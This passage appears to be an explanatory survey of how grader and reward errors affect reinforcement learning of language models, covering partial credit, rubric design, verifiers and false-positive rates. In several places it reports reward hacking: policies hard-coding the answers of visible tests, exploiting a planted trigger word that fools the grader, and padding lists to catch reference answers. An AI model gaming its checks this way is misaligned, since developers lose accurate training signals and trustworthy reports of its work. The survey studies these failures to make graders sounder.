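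| Reward used in training | LiveCodeBench, Lua version | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With partial reward, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With partial reward, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The difference on LiveCodeBench could be due to chance, because two other full-credit runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The much larger drop on Codeforces is better evidence of harm, although it was measured on only 105 problems.

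GRPO can magnify a reward as small as 0.2. Suppose a group consists of four programs that print "0" and earn 0.2, and four that crash and earn 0. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the programs that print "0" had earned 1. The size of a partial reward matters only when the group also contains a response that earns a third reward value, and on hard problems there is often no such response.

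The grader applied its rule correctly, because the programs did run. The problem was the rule, which gave a middling reward to programs that had made no progress on the task. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt, and models learned to write those tests' answers directly into the program. They decided to give no partial reward.

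### Partial reward that keeps the same best policy

A designer can avoid rewarding an unfinished response more than a finished one. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) divide a reference solution into "reasoning points", which are the intermediate results followed by the final answer. A response scores one for each point it reaches. The method splits the response into segments and rewards each segment for the new points it adds.

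Scoring a response only by how many of the reference solution's points it reaches could penalise a better method. Suppose the reference solution has four points, the last of which is the right answer. One response reaches the first three and stops, earning 3. Another finds the right answer by a different route that passes through only one of the earlier points, earning 2, so training would favour the unfinished response.

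The researchers prevent this with a rule they call shortcutting, which counts a point as reached once the response has reached all the later points that depend on it. Every point leads to the final answer, so a right answer earns all four points, while an unfinished response can earn at most three. So if some policy can always reach the right answer, the policies that maximise this reward are the same ones that maximise a reward for the final answer alone.

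The condition matters because the best available policy may solve a problem only some of the time. Suppose a problem is worth ten points. One strategy always earns eight but never finds the answer. Another finds the answer half the time, earning all ten points, and otherwise earns two, for an average of six. Under partial reward, the strategy that never solves the problem therefore earns more on average.

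The guarantee also covers where training should end up, not how long it takes to get there. The middling reward in Shang and colleagues' theorem also leaves the best response unchanged, yet training can still stall. The practical question is whether the points lead the policy towards complete solutions.

They did so on long synthetic mathematics problems. The table shows success rates for a small Qwen3 model after the same amount of training with each reward. A larger n means a longer chain of reasoning.

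| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, given to the whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, given to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Points helped most on longer problems, where the policy rarely reached the answer by chance. Rewarding logically correct segments worked much less well, probably because a segment can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

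Shortcuts also harm training, because a lucky guess gets full credit even though the response skipped the reasoning. In another test, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on very hard problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response. It began to guess early and stop reasoning. A policy trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, too short for the initial model to solve any of the problems, did better when both had 16,000 tokens at test time. The researchers suggest that the longer limit let the policy get just close enough to the answer to make guessing worthwhile.

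A grader must also decide which points a response has reached. On the synthetic mathematics problems, the grader was a Gemini model. The guarantee assumes these decisions are right, so a grader that credits half-finished points could bring back over-crediting.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

All these examples depend on the policy producing more of whatever earns credit, which it can't do when errors are random. In their review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stop progress or reverse it.

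In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions used to train Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and different settings, random reward errors lowered models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points.

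Grader errors that a policy can trigger are more dangerous, even when they are rare at first. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers altered a grader so that it accepted wrong answers containing a particular trigger. With the trigger "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the policy did not learn to use it.

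The damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage, which is how much more reward it earned than average. The push in Shang and colleagues' rule has the same form. A trigger does no harm if the policy never produces it or if it earns no more reward than the policy already gets.

### Training on leaky tests

Some errors are systematic but hard for a policy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied one kind using Python exercises whose original tests accept some wrong programs. For example, tests that don't include an empty list will always accept a program that fails only on empty lists.

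Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 exercises, five times with each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used newer tests, about 105 per exercise. Zhang then used the newer tests to grade both groups of models on exercises not used in training.

The training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original, looser tests than with the stricter ones. On the new exercises, however, the models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The looser tests therefore inflated the training reward without making the models measurably better or worse at programming.

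A detailed audit of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones found that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the newer tests or differences in convention. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, the newer tests rejected every program that had passed, so only those programs got a positive advantage.

Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests did not grow during training. Zhang found that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and that the 55 genuinely wrong programs from the most persistent leak were all different. This suggests that the policy kept making its existing mistakes rather than learning to exploit the tests. A likely reason is that each gap in the tests was specific to one exercise, so a mistake that passed there was no use on most others.

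The results don't show that leaky tests are safe in general. The models were small, training lasted 400 steps, and both groups improved by less than 3 points on new exercises, which left little room for a difference between them. Falsely rewarded programs didn't increase in two other small models either. A larger model might find a weakness that many of the tests share.

### Which kind of error over-crediting is

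Over-crediting is usually systematic, but whether a policy can exploit it depends on whether the same fault earns credit on many prompts. For example, a policy can learn to ignore the second half of a question and do so almost anywhere. If a reference answer omits the source of one river, a policy gains little from learning to exploit the omission, because it affects few prompts.

In one respect, a policy can exploit partly correct responses more easily than an odd trigger word, because it already produces them often. The advantage of partly correct responses shrinks as complete ones become common, so over-crediting is most dangerous early in training or on prompts that remain hard.

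During training, the exploitation rate rose under the weak rubric grader, and the policy rewarded when its responses contained reference answers learned to write longer lists. Both results would be unlikely if the grading errors were random, and both occurred with ordinary graders, without a researcher planting a trigger.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically how reward can rise while correctness falls. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. If p is the share of responses the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are incorrect, the policy's true success rate is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 40% to 60% during training while q rises from 25% to 60%. The reward increases by half, but the true success rate falls from 30% to 24%.

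The change in q depends on two effects. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favours them more as they become more common. Second, an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also change the balance between correct responses and accepted errors, which can either add to the first effect or outweigh it. A rise in q can therefore reinforce itself, but q doesn't have to keep rising.

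A developer can't reliably detect the problem from the rewards alone. Suppose one developer counts "It ends at 9:15" as a complete answer and another requires the bus as well, but both use a grader that accepts it. Their training runs would have the same responses, rewards and updates, even though the second developer's policy is learning to leave out required information. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record can tell such cases apart, or guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the rejection of correct responses. To do either, the developer needs information from outside the grader, such as human checks on some of the responses it accepted.

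## Ways to make graders stricter, and what they cost

A developer whose grader passes incomplete responses can switch to a stronger model, which helped in the rubric experiments, or change the grading procedure. Most changes to the procedure have the grader judge smaller pieces. The developer then has to combine the verdicts into one score, and a bad rule for doing so can undo the benefit.

### Splitting a criterion and recombining the verdicts

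A rubric for the cinema question might have a single compound criterion: "Says that the film ends at 9:15 and that the user can catch the 9:30 bus." A careless grader may credit the response "It ends at 9:15" because it meets half of the criterion. If the criterion is split in two, the grader checks the bus separately, and the response clearly fails that part.

If the compound criterion is the whole rubric, a correct grader gives this response 0. Splitting the criterion and averaging the verdicts raises the score to 0.5. Adding three minor criteria that the response meets (being short, friendly and free of jargon) raises it to 0.8. The table compares this response with one that answers both questions but is long and unfriendly.

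| Rule for combining the five verdicts | Complete, but long and unfriendly | Omits the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average, with the time and the bus counting three times as much | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Require all five criteria | 0 | 0 |
| Require the time and the bus, then average | 0.60 | 0 |

Only the last rule fails the incomplete response and still gives the complete one credit.

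Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, a response gets credit three times for the same recommendation because three criteria overlap. To correct this, they have a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time, then calculate weights from the comparisons. Compared with equal weights, this improved accuracy at picking the better of two responses by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on all six benchmarks. The biggest gain was on the precise-instruction prompts from RewardBench 2. The researchers chose two settings separately for each benchmark, so the gains might be smaller on new data.

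Weights alone can't make a requirement absolute. If an essential criterion has three times the weight of each minor one, it outweighs two of them but not four. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore use a gate. They label each criterion essential or additional, and a response gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. A response that half meets one essential criterion still passes the gate but loses some of that criterion's weight.

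A gate also magnifies the grader's mistakes, as does the rule that fails an answer for one incorrect sentence. If a grader wrongly marks 10% of met criteria as unmet, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all five of a gate's essential criteria will pass only 59% of the time.

### Why two studies disagree about splitting

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that it helped to split the question of whether a response is correct into narrower questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts by AI agents at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The questions were whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected format, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. The researchers think a grader given a compound question often focuses on the most noticeable part.

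The score from each question alone identified the successful attempt in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs, and averaging the three scores raised this to 78.3%. Some of the gain may come from averaging more scores, since repeating an evaluation 16 times in another test raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting one broad question into narrow ones, because it tests the three narrow questions together against each one alone, not against the broad question.

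The same study offers a different way to detect small faults, which is to average a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge normally reports only its most likely score. If it gives a 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, it reports 5, whereas the weighted average is 4.6. In one task, two agents sped up a slow database query, but only the successful one checked the new query's results against the original database. An ordinary judge using a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 runs and never ranked the failed attempt higher. The weighted average on a 20-point scale had no ties, and it ranked the successful attempt higher in 77 runs and the failed attempt higher in 23. A weighted average can help a developer choose between two attempts, but both attempts could still score high enough to pass.

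By contrast, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, recommend grading with one rubric in a single call. They compared this with four alternatives, two of which involve splitting:

- In criteria decomposition, the model o4-mini turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and a program tunes their weights on synthetic answers.
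- In the list-of-items method, the grader judges each item on an existing list in a separate call, and a program adds up the verdicts.

The other two alternatives rewrite the rubric or the prompt automatically. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grades, as a percentage of the grading scale, for two of the five models.

| Material graded | Form of splitting | GPT-4.1: single rubric | GPT-4.1: split | GPT-4o mini: single rubric | GPT-4o mini: split |
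|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Decomposition | 13.4% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Responses to harmful requests | Decomposition | 9.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| Biology answers | List of items | 12.0% | 14.4% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| DNA-ordering tasks | List of items | 3.8% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

Decomposition did worse than a single rubric for all five models on both tests where the researchers tried it. The list method did worse on the DNA-ordering tasks, but on the biology answers it helped the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. There were only 48 biology answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

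The study's main result, that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric, so it is not evidence against splitting.

Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree. Kwok and colleagues only had to rank two attempts, so a mistake that raised both scores equally did no harm, whereas Dev and colleagues needed each score to match an expert's, so the same mistake counted in full. The criteria also came from different sources. Experts had given each essay one overall grade, and o4-mini had to invent parts and weights that would reproduce it. The biology answers already had lists of 1 to 22 required items, which makes it more natural to judge each item separately. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models gained on the biology answers because they struggle to apply many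 criteria at once.

Splitting a criterion is therefore most promising when it already contains separate requirements, especially if the grader is a small model. Neither study shows whether splitting reduces over-crediting in particular, because both measures also count under-crediting.

### Scoring each sub-question

An exam problem with several parts is already divided into pieces that a grader can score separately. *StructVRM* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes a verifier that gives each sub-question, or each blank within one, a 0 or a 1. For a four-part problem, it might return [1, 1, 0, 1] if only the third answer is wrong. The verifier matched experts' judgments 96.83% of the time, and it can accept equivalent answers that a text comparison would reject.

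To train a policy, the method averages these scores, so the example earns 0.75. The average doesn't show which part is wrong. If four responses to the same problem each miss a different part, they all earn 0.75, and the group gives GRPO no training signal. Yet the separate scores show that the policy can solve every part.

The score also depends on whether the program averages over sub-questions or over blanks. If the first sub-question has one blank and the second has three, a response that gets only the first sub-question wrong earns 0.5 when sub-questions count equally and 0.75 when blanks count equally. The paper includes a formula for each method.

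On the researchers' own set of science problems, the policy scored 79.23 after the full training and 76.66 after training without the verifier. This difference supports using detailed verdicts, but it doesn't show that averaging them works better than requiring every part to be right. A developer can avoid some of the loss by storing the separate scores and reporting the share of wholly correct responses alongside the average.

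### Extracting a value without seeing the target

A grader that is shown the reference answer may credit a response with that answer even if the response doesn't state it. For example, suppose a question asks what time a clock in a picture shows, and the reference answer is 3:40. If the response says only that "the hour hand is past the three", the grader may treat the missing minutes as implied.

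Yu and colleagues split grading between a language model and a program. The model receives the question, the response and a description of the value to look for, and extracts the value that the response gives. It is not given the reference answer or the picture, because it could use either to fill in what the response omits. The program then compares the extracted value with the reference.

The program has to check a value, not the model's judgment. For example, the researchers rule out asking the model whether the response "correctly states" that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle, then having the program check that the model answered "true". The model would still be grading a compound criterion by itself.

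The researchers constructed 1,000 faulty responses to test the method. The table shows the false-positive rate with the full method and with each of two changes to it.

| Fault in the response | Full method | Model also sees the reference values | No checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
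| Designed to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The extra strictness barely affected accuracy on ordinary responses, which stayed between 94.6% and 95.3%. But when a response had no final answer, the grader still passed 11.5% of the criteria it should have failed. Such responses can mention the right answer several times while reasoning without ever settling on it. The method also can't cover every criterion. About 39% of the criteria in the grader's training data had no value that a program could check, so a language model had to judge them.

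Another step in the method can bring over-crediting back. To separate similar responses, it stretches their scores on each criterion within a group. Suppose two responses transcribe the text in an image, one with a single mistake and one with ten, and score 0.98 and 0.91. If these are the highest and lowest scores in the group and the method's threshold is 0.5, they become 1 and 0.5. The response with one mistake then passes the gate as if it had none.

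Policies trained with the whole method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies trained only on final answers. The method also adds rubrics and the gate, so these gains don't measure the value of extraction alone.

### Training a grader on partly correct answers

Another option is to train the grader on partly correct answers. The StructVRM verifier was trained on more than 200,000 answers with a label for each sub-question. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a family of verifiers trained to check final answers, both for testing models and for rewarding them. Such a verifier will probably reject incomplete lists reliably only if its training data label them as wrong.

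Real examples with reliable labels are scarce, partly because students' answers are private. Šindelář, Prášil and colleagues (2026), in *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading*, generated substitutes for confidential answers from PISA, an international test of school students. A language model performed these steps:

1. It wrote questions about a short text.
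2. It wrote a rubric for each question that defined full, partial and no credit.
3. It wrote five answers for each level of credit. The partial answers had to misread the text in a plausible way or leave out something required.
4. It checked each answer against the instructions, and the pipeline discarded those that didn't fit.

The researchers then tried three ways of selecting the synthetic answers that most resembled the real ones. The first two didn't help. The third made a small grading model more accurate on the real answers than random selection did, by an average of 2.1 percentage points in the first experiment and 1.2 in repeat runs. These gains come from better data selection. The researchers did not compare training with and without partly correct answers.

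The synthetic answers were also much easier to grade. With examples from the full synthetic set in its prompt, Qwen3-8B graded about 92% of the synthetic answers correctly but only 61% of the real ones. A generator told to omit one required point probably omits it more cleanly than a student does. The checker trained on artificial gaps in evidence had a similar problem with human-labelled examples. A developer who trains a grader this way therefore needs real partly correct answers for the final test.

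### Rubrics for agents that use computers

Splitting a task into criteria can also penalise the same mistake more than once. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues encountered this while designing a grader for agents that browse websites and fill in forms (*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). One of their tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. A rubric might give one point each for identifying the product, finding it on Amazon and ordering it. An agent that misreads the magazine's list and orders another brand would lose all three points for one mistake.

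The researchers instead write criteria that don't overlap and don't penalize later steps for an earlier error. The agent might then earn two points out of three for correctly finding and ordering the product it had chosen. This score reflects its work more fairly, but the user still has the wrong face wash. The grader therefore gives a separate pass-or-fail verdict on whether the user got what they asked for, and this agent would fail.

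They also have the grader write the rubric before it sees the agent's work, since a model that sees the work first tends to write criteria to match it. They try to remove requirements that the task never stated, because these make the grader reject complete work.

The table compares the finished grader, the Universal Verifier, with two older ones on 140 attempts.

| Grader | Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
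|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

Switching to GPT-5.2 made both older graders stricter, but it made WebJudge less informative because the added false negatives outweighed the drop in false positives. The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed attempt, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. The researchers developed it using these 140 attempts, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy. On 106 attempts that outside annotators labelled, its false-positive rate was 8% and its false-negative rate was 31%.

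Some of the rejections may be correct. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the outside annotators judged successful before reading its reasoning. After they read it, the figure fell to 35%, mostly because they noticed failures they had missed. The reasoning may also have misled some of them, so the true rate of wrongful rejection is uncertain.

### When refusing correct work costs more

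Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were artificial corruptions, so the model might pass more of the near misses that a policy produces naturally.

The table compares a grader with these error rates with an invented lenient one, assuming that errors are random.

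| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 39.2% | 5% |
| J | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Share of passed responses that are correct, if the policy is right 50% of the time | 97% | 83% |
| The same share, if the policy is right 5% of the time | 62% | 20% |
| Groups of eight with a correct response that passes, if the policy is right 5% of the time | 22% | 32% |

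The lenient grader has the higher J, but on hard prompts four-fifths of the responses it passes are wrong. The strict grader passes far fewer wrong responses but wastes more of the rare groups that contain a correct response. Both kinds of error therefore do the most harm when the policy rarely succeeds.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that compared false negatives with false positives at an equal J of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under a correct grader. This is some reason to prefer the stricter of two equally informative graders. The case is stronger if a policy can learn to trigger the false positives, as it often can with omissions.

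Rejecting correct responses also slows training. In an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Fixing such errors raised a policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. Rejections can also be systematic. In one experiment, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

A developer who knows how often a grader rejects correct responses and accepts incomplete ones can adjust training for those errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes an adjustment that improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. But it assumes that errors are random, so it can't identify which responses the grader got wrong.

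Another approach is to recheck only the responses that a rule has rejected. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a small language model did this, and the policy gained 2.6 to 2.8 points while each training step took 6% longer. The study does not report how many wrong responses the second checker let through. The second check could reintroduce over-crediting, since o3 accepted an incomplete set of solutions that a strict rule had rejected. The second checker therefore needs an explicit instruction to require every part of the answer.

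The harm from strictness also depends on how the developer uses the verdict. If a doctor will act on a response without checking it, accepting one that lacks a warning may do far more harm than rejecting a correct one. In a test that compares models, wrong rejections distort the ranking if the grader rejects one model's correct answers more often because of their wording. Wrong rejections matter least when a program needs only one good response from many. With a false-negative rate of 39.2% and independent errors, the strict grader would reject all four correct responses in a batch only 2.4% of the time, but it would reject a batch's only correct response 39.2% of the time.
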